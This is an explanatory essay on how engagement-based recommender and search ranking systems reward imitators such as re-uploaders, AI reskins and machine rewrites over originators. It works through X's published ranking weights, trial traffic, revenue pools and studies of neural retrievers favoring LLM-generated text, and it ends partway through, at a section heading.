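# Recommender objectives that reward imitators, and how to design ranking systems that favor originators

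## How ranking systems choose what people see

A ranking system is software that decides which items a person sees and in what order. Search engines are ranking systems that order web pages in response to a query. Recommenders, which fill feeds such as TikTok's For You page, are ranking systems that have no query, so they order items based on a guess about the person. Both have far more items than people have time to look at, so the order determines whose work gets seen. Small differences in score can become large differences in visibility. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) points out that this would happen even if the system predicted every user's tastes perfectly.

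Most large feeds rank items by an engagement objective, a score built from predicted user actions such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. This score does not account for who made an item first. The originator of a work or piece of information is the person or organization that first produced it. An imitator supplies a copy, an item that takes most of its value from someone else's earlier item. Copies range from exact re-uploads to AI paraphrases. An engagement objective can reward imitators as much as originators, or more, and generative AI has made imitation very easy.

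### Finding candidates

Suppose a potter posts a video of a glazing method she developed herself. The platform holds millions of recent items, and running its best model on all of them for every viewer would take too much computation, so it first narrows them to a manageable pool with a faster search. On X, formerly Twitter, a single request gathers a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026. Some of those posts come from accounts the viewer follows, and the rest come from a similarity search across the whole platform.

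The similarity search runs on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, arranged so that similar items lie close together. The system gives each user a list of the same length and multiplies the two lists entry by entry, then adds up the results. Mathematicians call this sum a dot product:

s(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Here p is the user's list and q is the item's. In an invented example with two entries, one for crafts and one for comedy, a viewer at (0.9, 0.1) and the glazing video at (0.8, 0.2) score 0.74, while the same viewer and a stand-up clip at (0.1, 0.9) score 0.18. Real lists are longer, and in the classic systems that De Pasquale and colleagues describe, k, the number of entries, was typically between 20 and 100. Nobody named the entries in advance, because training found whatever numbers best predicted past behavior. The standard design today,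 called a two-tower model, uses one neural network for users and another for items.

Those numbers can come from behavior or from content. A system that uses behavior places videos A and B together if the people who watched A to the end also tended to watch B to the end. It needs no information about what the videos contain. Content-based recommendation uses the item's own title, frames, sound or text. Modern systems mix the two, but the potter's video is new and has no behavioral data, so at first the system must place it by content alone. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

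Content signals can be sparse, and they are easy to game. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) describes an Asian short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users whose recommender used only one piece of descriptive metadata, the title with its hashtags. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) edited only the packaging of new videos, which raised a video by 32 percentile points in the rankings of audiences with no particular interest in it. They also found that a model ranked new items best when it saw only the body of the video, without the cover or title. The packaging therefore let suppliers influence the ranking without making it better. Using the body still doesn't protect the potter from imitators, because a re-upload of her video has the same body and will land in almost the same place.

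### Scoring

A heavier model now examines each candidate and estimates how likely this particular viewer is to take each of a list of actions. The ranking score is a weighted sum of those estimates:

score(u, i) = Σ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

The sum runs over the actions a, P is the predicted probability that user u takes action a on item i, and w is the weight the platform has chosen for that action. In its May 2026 documentation, X gives this formula and lists fifteen actions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. By August the list had grown to about sixty.

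*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the August release, lists the weights. A like counted 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20, while "not interested" counted −43.2 and a report −234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of an action, not by a count of past actions, so rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking the glazing video, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.5% chance of copying the link and a 0.1% chance of tapping "not interested". The score is then 0.050 + 0.050 + 0.100 − 0.043, about 0.157. X adjusts the weights often. By early December, "not interested" was at −55.72 and a like at 0.708, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the newest code.

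The formula has no term for whether an account made what it posted, although X's system does use the identity of the posting account. A re-upload of the glazing video that draws the same predictions therefore gets the same score, 0.157. The model also can't compare the two versions, because X deliberately scores each candidate independently of the others to keep scores stable and reusable. X removes duplicates before scoring, but its filters check for repeated post identifiers and reposts of the same post, so they miss a stolen video uploaded again under a new identifier.

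Mick also found a filter that would show only one post per feed when several accounts post the same image. X had built it and left it switched off. Even if X turned it on, the filter would keep the best-scoring copy, which may not be the earliest.

X is the best-documented case because it publishes code, though not all of it. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calling an earlier release "redacted". The August release was much fuller, but in December Mick still found one ranking switch missing from the public code. Other companies publish only descriptions. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists predictions such as how likely a viewer is to click on the author's profile, open the comments or turn on the sound. It also lists a language model's judgment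 of how informative a post is, so the list is not purely about engagement. None of the listed predictions concerns who made the item first, but Meta says it lists only some of the significant ones, so an unlisted one may.

### Re-ranking

Platforms adjust the sorted list before showing it, mostly to stop one account or subject from filling the screen. On X, as JOPR describes the August code, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Another step penalizes posts that are too similar to one another.

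X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 when the viewer does not follow its author. For such a viewer, the potter's 0.157 becomes about 0.118. If the viewer follows an aggregator, an account that mainly republishes other people's work, and the aggregator uploads the same video, the copy keeps the full 0.157 and ranks above the original. The code favors "original" posts over replies and reposts, but "original" there describes a type of post, so the aggregator's upload also counts as original.

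### Trial traffic and wider distribution

So far, the predictions for the potter's video are guesses based on its content and her account. To improve them, the platform has to show the video to some people and see how they react. The first impressions a platform gives a new item for this purpose are called trial traffic. According to Tech Brew (2020), TikTok showed a new clip to a small group, in between more popular videos, and pushed it to more people if the group responded well. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) illustrates the process with pools of 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers, where an item must beat the average of similar items to leave each pool.

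*SocRipple* (2025) proposes showing a new video first to the creator's followers and then to people whose embeddings resemble those of viewers who liked it. This helps creators who already have followers. X's August code could help those who don't, by lifting one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, provided the post had fewer than 1,000 impressions. Mick reports that by December the follower limit had risen to 50,000 and the boost lasted for a post's first two hours or 200 views.

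If the trial goes well, the video is distributed more widely. The system now has data on how viewers responded to it, so the similarity search can find it for people who have never searched for pottery, and each new reaction is used in later predictions. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a rich-get-richer loop in which early engagement brings exposure, which brings more engagement, while the system can't distinguish items nobody wanted from those nobody saw. A copy that gets through its trial first, or comes from a larger account, can enter this loop before the original.

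A platform has a limited number of views for testing new items. According to Zou and Xu, if it can give N new items a total of V trial views a day, and each view yields c bits of information about quality, it can learn at most cV/N bits per item on average. V depends on how much time people have, so it does not grow with uploads. If uploads rise a hundredfold, the limit per item falls to a hundredth of what it was. The platform could instead keep the number of trial viewers per item fixed, but if untested videos take up 10% of viewing today, a tenfold rise in uploads would make them take up all of it.

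Even when trials are accurate, most items that pass will be mediocre if good items are rare enough. Zou and Xu suppose that 90% of good items pass a trial and only 10% of mediocre ones do. About 30% of the items that pass are good when 5% of uploads are good, but less than half a percent are when only 0.05% of uploads are good. In their simulation of the three pools, with a fixed budget and a fixed number of good items, the system still worked when uploads tripled, but at ten times the original volume good items made up only about 12% of the top pool. The parameters are illustrative, and changing them one at a time moved the breaking point anywhere from about three to about forty times the original volume. I would therefore rely only on the model's direction, which follows from the arithmetic.

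### The score is a proxy

A video platform wants people to come back and advertisers to pay, while users want something worth their time. TikTok names opportunities for "original and creative expression" among the fundamental criteria for its recommender. Software cannot observe any of this directly, so the ranking system optimizes a proxy, a score based on measurable signals such as likes. This is the alignment problem in its simplest form, because the score can rise without these goals being met.

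Ranking by engagement can conflict with what users value even when nobody is trying to game the system. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. They found that the engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side and that users said made them feel worse about that side. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a conflict between what the For You feed served and the values its users professed. Stanford University (2026) reports Epstein's explanation that platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure.

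Suppliers then widen the gap by making or altering content to suit the ranking rule and gain exposure. Such content is called adversarial supply. Suppliers can see what ranks well, and many earn money when their content does. The effect on a score is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. For example, completion rate may track quality well among videos whose makers never think about it, but it becomes a much weaker sign of quality once makers cut every video to maximize it.

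Zou and Xu's simulation separates the effect of gaming from the effect of volume. When uploads tripled without gaming, almost all the items in the top pool were still good. When uploads tripled and the added ones were built to just clear the trial metrics, good items fell to about 7% of the pool. More trial views would not have helped much, because the trials were already precise enough but measured the wrong thing.

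Replies carry a high weight in X's ranking, which rewards posts written to attract them. X's recent code includes a small countermeasure, a set of labels, added in November 2026, that mark such posts. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count toward the ranking of a labeled post. Mick thinks the rule is live but could not confirm it.

### AI-generated, low-quality and unoriginal

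Complaints about feeds full of "slop" tend to conflate three properties that a designer has to keep separate: how an item was made, how good it is, and whose work it is based on. An item can do badly on any one of these and be fine on the other two.

- **AI-generated only.** Zou's team makes science videos by having a language model write a program that draws every frame. Zou checks each video in person and takes responsibility for the content. The team now finishes three to five a day, where one used to take five days. If the explanation is the team's own and it is sound, the video is neither a copy nor bad.
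- **Low-quality only.** A man films his own garden for twenty minutes with the lens half covered and the wind drowning out his voice. No AI took part and he copied nobody. The industrial version is older than generative AI: Demand Media paid freelancers 15 to 20 dollars a piece to write for search terms with high advertising prices, and put out more than four thousand articles and videos a day.
- **Unoriginal only.** An aggregator account re-uploads the potter's video in full resolution. A person filmed it, it is excellent, and it belongs to someone else.

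A detector for AI-generated material would flag Zou's team but miss the aggregator. A quality filter would block the gardener but let the aggregator through. Zou and Xu's simulation sorts items only into good and mediocre, so a crisp re-upload would count as good. The properties often occur together, as when someone has a model paraphrase a hundred popular articles overnight. But a rule against one is a poor substitute for a rule against another, and only the third property, copying, concerns originators.

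The terms in the weighted sum don't all have to measure engagement. Instagram's informativeness score does not. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-ranks a feed by having a language model label posts for values such as caring and tradition, each with its own weight. The same formula could include a term for originality, but that would require knowing whether something similar existed before and who made the earlier item, which no model can determine from a single item.

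The task for anyone designing or judging such a system is to give originators more exposure and money than imitators, and to keep doing so after suppliers adapt. The first step is to audit where the present objective rewards imitators, including whether similarity scoring itself favors copies and machine rewrites. The second is to predict how creators and publishers will respond to any new rule, using web search's two decades of experience with spam. The designer then needs ways to identify copies, establish who published first and measure how much copied material the feed delivers, because the designer cannot test a change to the score without them. Rewriting the score, the rewards and the rules for accounts that keep copying makes sense only after these steps.

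## Finding where an engagement objective pays imitators

An audit of an engagement objective can start with one original item and a copy of it. The auditor records what each supplier spent, including on failed uploads, and what each gained in views, followers and cash. If imitators' net gains are regularly larger than originators', the objective rewards copying.

An engagement objective can reward imitators in four ways. They can copy only proven hits and leave the failures to others. They can upload so much that they collect a large share of the trial traffic. They can bring existing followers to each new copy. And where a platform divides a pot of money by views, a view of a copy earns as much as any other view.

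The auditor needs a sample of pairs whose order of publication is already clear. The audit doesn't require a separate measurement of how much of the whole feed consists of copies.

### Who bears the cost of failure

Most videos fail, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will. Suppose an originator makes ten videos at $100 each. Nine earn nothing and one becomes a hit worth $1,500, so she has spent $1,000 and nets $500. Now let imitators copy the hit. Assume that all versions split the $1,500 equally and that copies keep arriving as long as a share covers the cost of making one. If a copy costs c dollars, the number that enter is the largest whole number n for which

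1,500 / (n + 1) ≥ c

| Cost of a copy | Copies that enter | Share of each version | Originator's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 0 | $1,500 | +$500 |
| $750 | 1 | $750 | −$250 |
| $100 | 14 | $100 | −$900 |
| $1 | 1,499 | $1 | −$999 |

If a copy costs $800, the first one would bring in $750 and lose $50, so nobody makes it. At $100, a copy costs the same as one of the originator's videos. The imitators have no better tools or cheaper labor than she has. Their only advantage is that they make one video per hit while she makes ten, so a hit costs them $100 and her $1,000.

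Copying also does most of its damage before it becomes nearly free. A single copy turns her profit into a loss, and that copy becomes worth making once the cost falls to $750. The later fall from $100 to $1 adds another 1,485 copies to the feed but takes only $99 more from her. The originators with the most to lose are therefore those whose work was expensive to imitate until recently. Guitarists are an example, since passing off a guitarist's performance as your own used to require learning the guitar.

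To break even, the originator must keep $1,000 of the $1,500, or two thirds. In general, the share she needs is the cost of all her attempts divided by the revenue from the hit. An auditor can estimate it from a platform's records of how often originators succeed and a survey of what their work costs. This share matters more than the number of copies. Five hundred copies that cost $1 each to make could break even on the remaining $500 without causing her a loss. The share also determines how many copies a platform would have to detect.

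The example overstates the harm to the originator if she earns most of her money before the first copy appears, so the auditor should also record how long that copy took to appear. The example also assumes that copies add no viewers. Tang and Wikström, two media researchers in Australia, describe creators who take popular videos from Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, add AI translation and post them on TikTok. Many of these copies get hundreds of thousands or even millions of views despite clumsy dubbing. An originator who had no audience on TikTok may lose little, but the imitator still collects everything her work earns there.

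Tang and Wikström were part of a team that did ethnographic research on AI video producers in China between 2023 and 2025, with access to people who usually hide their identities. According to *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary of the study by the ADM+S Centre, a research center, the producers derive a formula from videos that have already gone viral. They test ideas before mass production and quickly drop whatever fails to attract attention. This is close to the imitator's position in the example, although producers who test still have some failures of their own. Ethnography is good evidence of how these people work, but it can't reliably show how common the practice is. A video that borrows a format also isn't necessarily a copy, since most of its value may come from a new joke.

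BBC Verify, the BBC's investigations unit, reported much closer copies on November 22, 2026. In reskinning, an account takes a creator's video and replaces the person in it with an AI character, usually leaving the joke, choreography and background unchanged. *AI reskinning* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), a Greek report on the investigation, names one tool that does this to any video a user uploads.

The British guitarist Sophie Lloyd found her playing attributed to AI-generated women. One Facebook account had posted hundreds of short videos of a guitarist named "Mila Vasari". The BBC matched at least three of them to Lloyd's, down to the facial expressions, and found no evidence that Vasari exists. Lloyd had already described the problem in June in *It was identical. Same room, same guitar, same movements* (Borg, 2026), for which Borg interviewed several guitarists whose videos scammers had altered.

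Kjetil Krogstad, a Norwegian who dances in a suit while holding a teacup, learned from his followers in March that an AI-generated rabbit was doing his dance. The rabbit video got millions of views, more than the original, according to *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改，被用于产品推广和诈骗* (2026), a summary of the BBC's findings in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. The account behind it was also promoting a course on making money from AI content. Tina Kendall, who studies internet culture at Anglia Ruskin University, told the BBC that such accounts typically look for videos that are already popular and use tools to copy them automatically.

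These cases show that a copy can outperform its original, but not how often this happens, because creators and their fans notice the copies that spread and rarely the ones that reach only forty people. A platform can use its own logs to take a sample of hits, find every copy of each one, including the failures, and compute the average return per copy.

Imitators were using this route before generative AI. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, wrote an internal report on troll farms, groups that ran networks of pages and filled them with posts that had already gone viral elsewhere. *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook before 2020 election* (Karen Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) describes the report. Three quarters of the 140 million followed none of the pages and saw the posts because Facebook's ranking put them there. Allen pointed out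 that Facebook did not penalize pages for unoriginal posts, and that a post that had gone viral once would probably do so again. Because he had Facebook's own data, his report is stronger evidence of scale than any outside investigation. But his figure measures the pages' reach, so it doesn't show how much copying contributed.

### The upload lottery

When a platform gives every new item a trial, suppliers have a reason to submit more items. Suppose a thousand people upload one video each and one operator uploads a thousand. If every video gets the same number of trial views, that operator gets half of all trial views.

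Suppose an upload has a 2% chance of passing its trial. The chance that at least one of 100 independent uploads passes is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A supplier who posts a hundred videos will probably succeed with at least one, even if each video would almost certainly fail on its own. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, told MPR News (2025) that the point of mass-produced AI video is "to basically win the algorithmic lottery".

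Whether an upload is worth making depends on its cost. If passing the trial earns $1,500, as in the earlier example, a 2% chance of passing is worth $30. Someone who spends $100 on each video loses $70 per upload on average, while someone who spends $1 gains $29. Cheap suppliers can therefore profit at odds that lose money for anyone who puts real work into a video. The trial rewards cheap work in general, including cheap original work. It favors imitators because copying is one of the cheapest ways to make a hundred videos, and because a copy of a proven hit should have better odds than 2%.

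The 87% holds only if the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others. One supplier's uploads are rarely independent because they tend to share a style and a subject. If viewers have tired of dancing cats, all hundred videos may fail together. Suppose the hundred videos are ten ideas in ten near-identical versions each, and all versions of an idea pass or fail together. The supplier then has only ten independent tries, and the chance of at least one pass drops to about 18%. If all hundred videos pass or fail together, the chance is 2%.

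In all of these cases the average stays at two passes per hundred uploads, but correlation makes the passes come in clusters. With ten ideas, the supplier usually gets nothing and occasionally gets ten passes at once, which compete with each other for the same viewers. An operator with savings can wait for a good month, but someone who needs one hit to pay the rent gains more from trying different ideas than from making more versions of the same one.

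The platform's testing affects the correlation too. In a small trial, the result depends partly on who happens to see the item, so the same video can fail one trial and pass another. Zou and Xu's model of trial pools gives a mediocre item a 10% chance of passing. If that 10% were pure luck, a video uploaded 20 times would have about an 88% chance of passing at least once. A larger trial, or one that uses earlier results for the same content, makes repeated tries less valuable. A designer can check this by submitting identical files from several test accounts and recording how many trial views each receives and how much the results differ.

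A typical creator in the Chinese research could make more than 50 videos a week, according to ADM+S Centre, and some creators reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. At 50 videos a week, that would be roughly 12 to 32 dollars per video, which is plenty for one made from a template in minutes but far too little for one that takes two days. Tang and Wikström found hundreds of TikTok videos of animals performing the same "motorbike dance", all animated with one AI template. Some accounts posted dozens of these videos a day.

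Operators also create more accounts. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tracked a TikTok network that made AI videos about British politics. The network grew from 29 accounts in June 2025 to 73 in October and posted 6,042 videos from May to early December, an average of about 83 per account. The method also works with human performers. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business whose "ghost creators" reached millions of Americans with nearly identical political videos.

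Auditors can find this by counting trial views per operator. They will miss it if they count per video, because each video's allotment looks fair. To identify operators, platforms can group accounts that share payment details, devices or files, then compare each group's share of trial traffic with its share of what people go on to watch.

### Reach that carries over

A new post's reach depends partly on the following its account has already built. X discounts posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so the potter's original must score a third higher than an aggregator's copy to tie with it in the feeds of people who follow only the aggregator. Systems that show new videos to the creator's followers first, as the *SocRipple* design does, also give large accounts a more receptive test audience.

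Platforms have good reason to let the reach of an account's past posts increase the reach of its new ones. People follow an account because they liked what it posted, which is evidence of what they will like next. But followers gained with copied posts count the same as followers gained with original ones, so each successful copy makes the next one more likely to succeed.

An account can keep the audience it gained from copied material after the copies are deleted. Token Runner's *The Joke Thieves* (2026) reports that an AI-generated comedian called Tiffany Sloan began posting on Instagram on September 11, 2026 and had more than 375,000 followers three weeks later. One clip had passed seven million views. On October 3, the comedian George Brett Olson posted a comparison of one of her jokes with his own earlier performance. By October 7, every post was gone, but the account was still live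 and had about 377,000 followers, far more than most working comedians have. Its operator could still have used that audience for other purposes. Reports differ on what happened to the account afterwards.

Old accounts may be valuable for the same reason. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified 26 channels that published political videos in English and Russian. Several dated from before 2025, the oldest from 2007. The spread of starting dates suggested to DFRLab that ordinary people had created the channels and that someone later turned them into content farms. Operators may have bought or taken over channels for their history, but some may simply have changed what they posted, and the smallest channel had 13 subscribers.

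An engineer can measure the effect of this route by scoring the same video twice, once under the originator's account and once under the imitator's, with everything else held fixed. The difference between the two scores comes from the account. The auditor should then count the followers gained from posts that the platform later judged to be copies, and check how many of those followers remained and what they watched next. If the imitator keeps the followers after a copy is removed, the platform has taken back only part of what the imitator gained.

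### Revenue pools

Creators usually earn more when they get more views, though payment methods vary. YouTube pays channels according to how many people watch their videos and see ads. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed Mark Lawrence I Garilao, who invents stories about AI-generated kittens, spends one or two hours on each video and made $9,000 in his best month. Because the stories are his own, his income is evidence of what someone who makes videos quickly can earn from views, but not of what copying earns. Under the same payment rule, an imitator with the same audience would also earn $9,000.

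Copies do wider damage when a platform sets aside a fixed sum and divides it by views. With a pool of R dollars and T views in total, a supplier with v views receives

R · v / T

If a $10,000 pool is divided across 10 million views, the potter receives $100 for her 100,000 views. If copies then bring in another 10 million views, her payment falls to $50, even if she keeps all her viewers and none of the copies are of her work. In the $1,500 example, only the person whose hit attracted imitators lost money, but a pool spreads the loss over every originator in it. Advertising revenue tied to each video avoids this dilution because an extra view brings in its own ad money, though copies can still take viewers away.

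Minimum requirements for payment can make the split worse for originators. NewsGuard reports that TikTok requires at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the last 30 days. If an original that would have had a million views splits them equally with 14 copies, each version gets about 67,000, below the minimum. An imitator can make up the difference by copying other people's hits, but the originator may have had only one hit that month and so gets nothing.

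An audit that covers only the platform's own payments will miss much of the income. Kendall lists three sources of income for reskinning accounts, which are subscription pages with adult content, meme coin promotion, and the platforms' payment programs. The "Mila Vasari" account linked to a page on Fanvue, a subscription site. Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED investigation, reports that Aylen Skye, an Instagram account with 250,000 followers, also linked to a Fanvue page and told the comedian Julia Jasunas's joke word for word, including the "ums" and "ahs". Cutting such accounts off from a creator fund would leave this business intact, because the feed would still send them customers. Instagram lists a viewer's predicted click on the author's profile among its ranking signals, and the profile is where accounts put such links.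 The auditor should therefore count profile visits and outgoing clicks as rewards too.

The income figures for this trade need some caution. Tang and Wikström interviewed Xiaonan, who sells courses and runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each. He said in a tutorial that he earned over US$5,500 from TikTok in one July. The earlier TikTok spammers that 404 Media investigated worked in a similar market, where influencers advertised incomes of $10,000 a month and others sold templates and stock clips. People who sell instruction have an interest in making the work look profitable, and those who tried it and earned nothing seldom give tutorials. Platform payment records would show what these accounts actually earn.

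### Do viewers simply prefer the copies?

More people watched the rabbit than watched Krogstad. A platform could reply that it should not overrule its viewers, and that ranking that favors originators would give people less of what they want. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, report that Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, defended treating AI-generated and human-made posts equally. On this view, people who like and share such posts have shown interest in them. The argument has some force, because a reskin can be funnier than its source, and a translation lets people enjoy something they couldn't otherwise understand.

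View counts are weak evidence that viewers prefer one version over another, however, because most viewers probably never saw both. The ranking system chose which one to show, and the routes above affect that choice. Krogstad's rabbit may have won because people like rabbits, or because it came from a better-placed account or had a luckier trial. To separate these explanations, the platform could show the original and the reskin to randomly chosen viewers, with each version shown once under a large account and once under a new one. If the rabbit does better under both accounts, viewers prefer the rabbit. If the large account does better with either video, the account explains at least part of the success.

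Suppose that in a fair test 120,000 people finish the rabbit video and 100,000 finish the original. The imitator has added something worth 20,000 completed views, but the objective credits the imitator's account with all 120,000. Viewers' taste for rabbits is a reason to show the rabbit video, but it doesn't determine who should get credit for the dance.

A choice between two existing videos also doesn't show what viewers want made next. In the $1,500 example with copies at $100, the audience gets fourteen more versions of a video it likes, and the originator loses $900. If she stops making videos, nobody has a new hit of hers to copy. Viewers could enjoy every copy and still be worse off a year later. How much worse depends on how many originators work for money, since many people would make a video like the teacup dance without being paid.

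Engagement can also diverge from what people say they value, as Milli and colleagues found for political posts on Twitter. The evidence on AI video is thinner. Li and Banks analyzed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written between January 2023 and October 2025. Some people complained about defects or about algorithms pushing the material, while others found it entertaining. Because Li and Banks searched for an insulting term, and partly in forums devoted to the subject, we can't tell from their sample how common either reaction is.

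*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube has begun testing surveys that ask viewers to flag AI slop. Surveys can detect dislike that doesn't show up in watch time, but they are a poor test for copying, because a viewer who has never seen the original can't report that someone took it. Lloyd complained that viewers of the fake guitarists don't know the work was hers.

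## Testing whether similarity scoring favors copies and machine rewrites

Similarity search also helps imitators because it places a copy next to its original, and therefore in front of the same viewers, before anyone has watched the copy. Some search models even rank a machine rewrite of a text above the original. An auditor can test for both effects with pairs of originals and copies.

### How a copy inherits an audience

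In the earlier example, the viewer at (0.9, 0.1) and the potter's glazing video at (0.8, 0.2) scored 0.74. Here are three new uploads that nobody has watched yet, with invented embeddings:

| New upload | Embedding | Score for this viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-upload of the glazing video | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.740 |
| AI reskin with a rabbit at the wheel | (0.78, 0.26) | 0.728 |
| Another potter's video about a different technique | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.570 |

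The re-upload ties with the original, and the reskin comes close. For any copy, the difference is

s(u, copy) − s(u, original) = p · d

where p is the user's list and d is the copy's embedding minus the original's. For the reskin, d is (−0.02, 0.06), which costs it 0.012 with the pottery fan. With a viewer at (0.2, 0.8), who mostly likes comedy, the reskin scores 0.044 more than the original.

A close copy has a small d, so it reaches nearly the same people. The direction of d also matters, because a small difference in score can decide which of two near-identical items ranks first. If copying moved items in random directions, copies would lose about as often as they won, but if it tends to move them in a direction that the model scores higher, imitators gain on average.

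In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite thousands of texts, and most rewrites stayed close to their originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings after rescaling both to length 1, so a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. Some embedding models give even unrelated texts fairly high values, so an auditor should compare any such figure with the values for unrelated pairs.

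How much of the original's audience a copy inherits depends on how the platform places new items. Many systems train a model to predict, from an item's content, the embedding that viewers' behavior would eventually give it. By the time an imitator copies the glazing video, thousands of viewers have corrected the original's embedding, and the platform may have trained the model on the result. If so, the platform uses what it learned from the potter's trial traffic to place the copy. It had no such data when it placed her video, and the more novel her video was, the less relevant data the platform had.

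*Sparse Contrastive Learning for Content-Based Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) proposes skipping the behavioral embeddings and comparing new items with existing ones by content alone. A copy would still inherit from its original, because the original is the existing item most similar to it.

A copy can inherit the original's popularity as well as its audience. In a dot product, an item with a longer vector scores higher with everyone who likes that kind of item, so popular items can end up with longer vectors. A content model trained to reproduce those vectors may give a copy of a hit a long one too. The cold-start design by Wang and colleagues prevents this by rescaling every new video's vector to length 1. The copy's vector still points in the same direction as the original's, so the copy still inherits the audience.

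Imitators can benefit from copying only part of a video. Wang and colleagues replaced part of a new video with footage from one that was popular with a chosen audience. Replacing 5% of the running time raised the video by 3.4 percentile points in that audience's rankings, and replacing half raised it by 23.9. The method worked even against a model that ignores covers and titles, the defense they otherwise recommend. They point out that a ranker should respond when the content changes, and that telling stolen footage from new footage is a provenance problem.

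Crafted pixel noise worked much less well. Before compression, one such attack put videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of target users, but ordinary video processing cut that to 0.6%. Designers should therefore worry more about borrowed footage and everyday edits. All of these tests ran offline on public data and used comments as a proxy for views.

Turning off similarity scoring would not help originators, because recommenders use it to show new pottery videos to people who like pottery. It also helps platforms detect copies.

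### Source bias

Dai and colleagues also found that machine rewrites often ranked above the texts they came from, and called this source bias. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, all written by people, without showing it the search queries. They then mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran queries whose correct answers they knew.

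On the abstracts, ANCE, a neural retriever that searches by embeddings, ranked a correct human-written text first for 15.3% of queries and a correct rewrite first for 24.7%. All four neural retrievers in the study favored the rewrites on both collections. Older methods that match keywords mostly favored the human texts. The bias toward rewrites was larger in re-rankers, slower models that reorder the top results. One re-ranker put a rewrite first about twice as often as an original.

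The rewrites did not seem to be better answers. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. By majority vote, they judged the two versions equally relevant in all the pairs of abstracts and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs. An imitator who paraphrases an article with AI could therefore both disguise the copying and raise the copy's rank.

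An early explanation for the bias was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine text usually has low perplexity, and Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers built on language models overrate such text. But the four original retrievers had also all been trained on MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Two studies in 2026 therefore tested whether the bias came from that training.

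The larger one is *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), published in April. It tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets of human texts and machine rewrites, and measured which source filled the top of the results. Each position i gets a weight that falls with rank, and a source's share, called NDSR, is the weight of the positions it holds divided by the total:

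wᵢ = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

NDSR(source) = (sum of wᵢ over results from that source) / (sum of all wᵢ)

ΔNDSR = NDSR(human) − NDSR(machine)

The study used the top five results, weighted 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387, for a total of 2.949. If human texts hold positions 2 and 5, their share is 1.018 / 2.949, or 0.345, and the machine share is 0.655. ΔNDSR is the human share minus the machine share, or −0.31. It ranges from −1, when all five results are machine text, to +1, when all five are human text. A value of −0.1 means that machine text holds 55% of the weighted positions.

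| Type of retriever | Models | Model–dataset combinations | Combinations leaning toward machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on relevance labels | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| General-purpose embedding models | 5 | 70 | 29 |
| Trained without labels | 3 | 42 | 16 |

All 70 results for the relevance-trained models were negative, and 61 were statistically significant. The models' averages ranged from about −0.10 to −0.12. The 14 datasets are not fully independent, because three share one collection of passages, but the contrast with the other two groups is still hard to attribute to chance. One general-purpose model, BCE, reached +0.642 on a climate dataset, while another, GTE, favored machine text on 13 datasets.

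Huang and colleagues then took the three models trained without labels and trained them further on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO itself, the score for one model, Contriever, fell from +0.280, a clear lean toward human text, to +0.012, almost no lean. Across all 14 datasets, its average fell from about +0.02 to −0.07.

The shift varied by dataset. On three datasets where Contriever had favored machine text, the extra training weakened that preference, in the largest case from −0.273 to −0.004. Relevance training seems to move models toward a mild preference for machine text whether they start above or below that level, so a model that starts with a strong preference can end up less biased.

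### Why relevance training favors machine text

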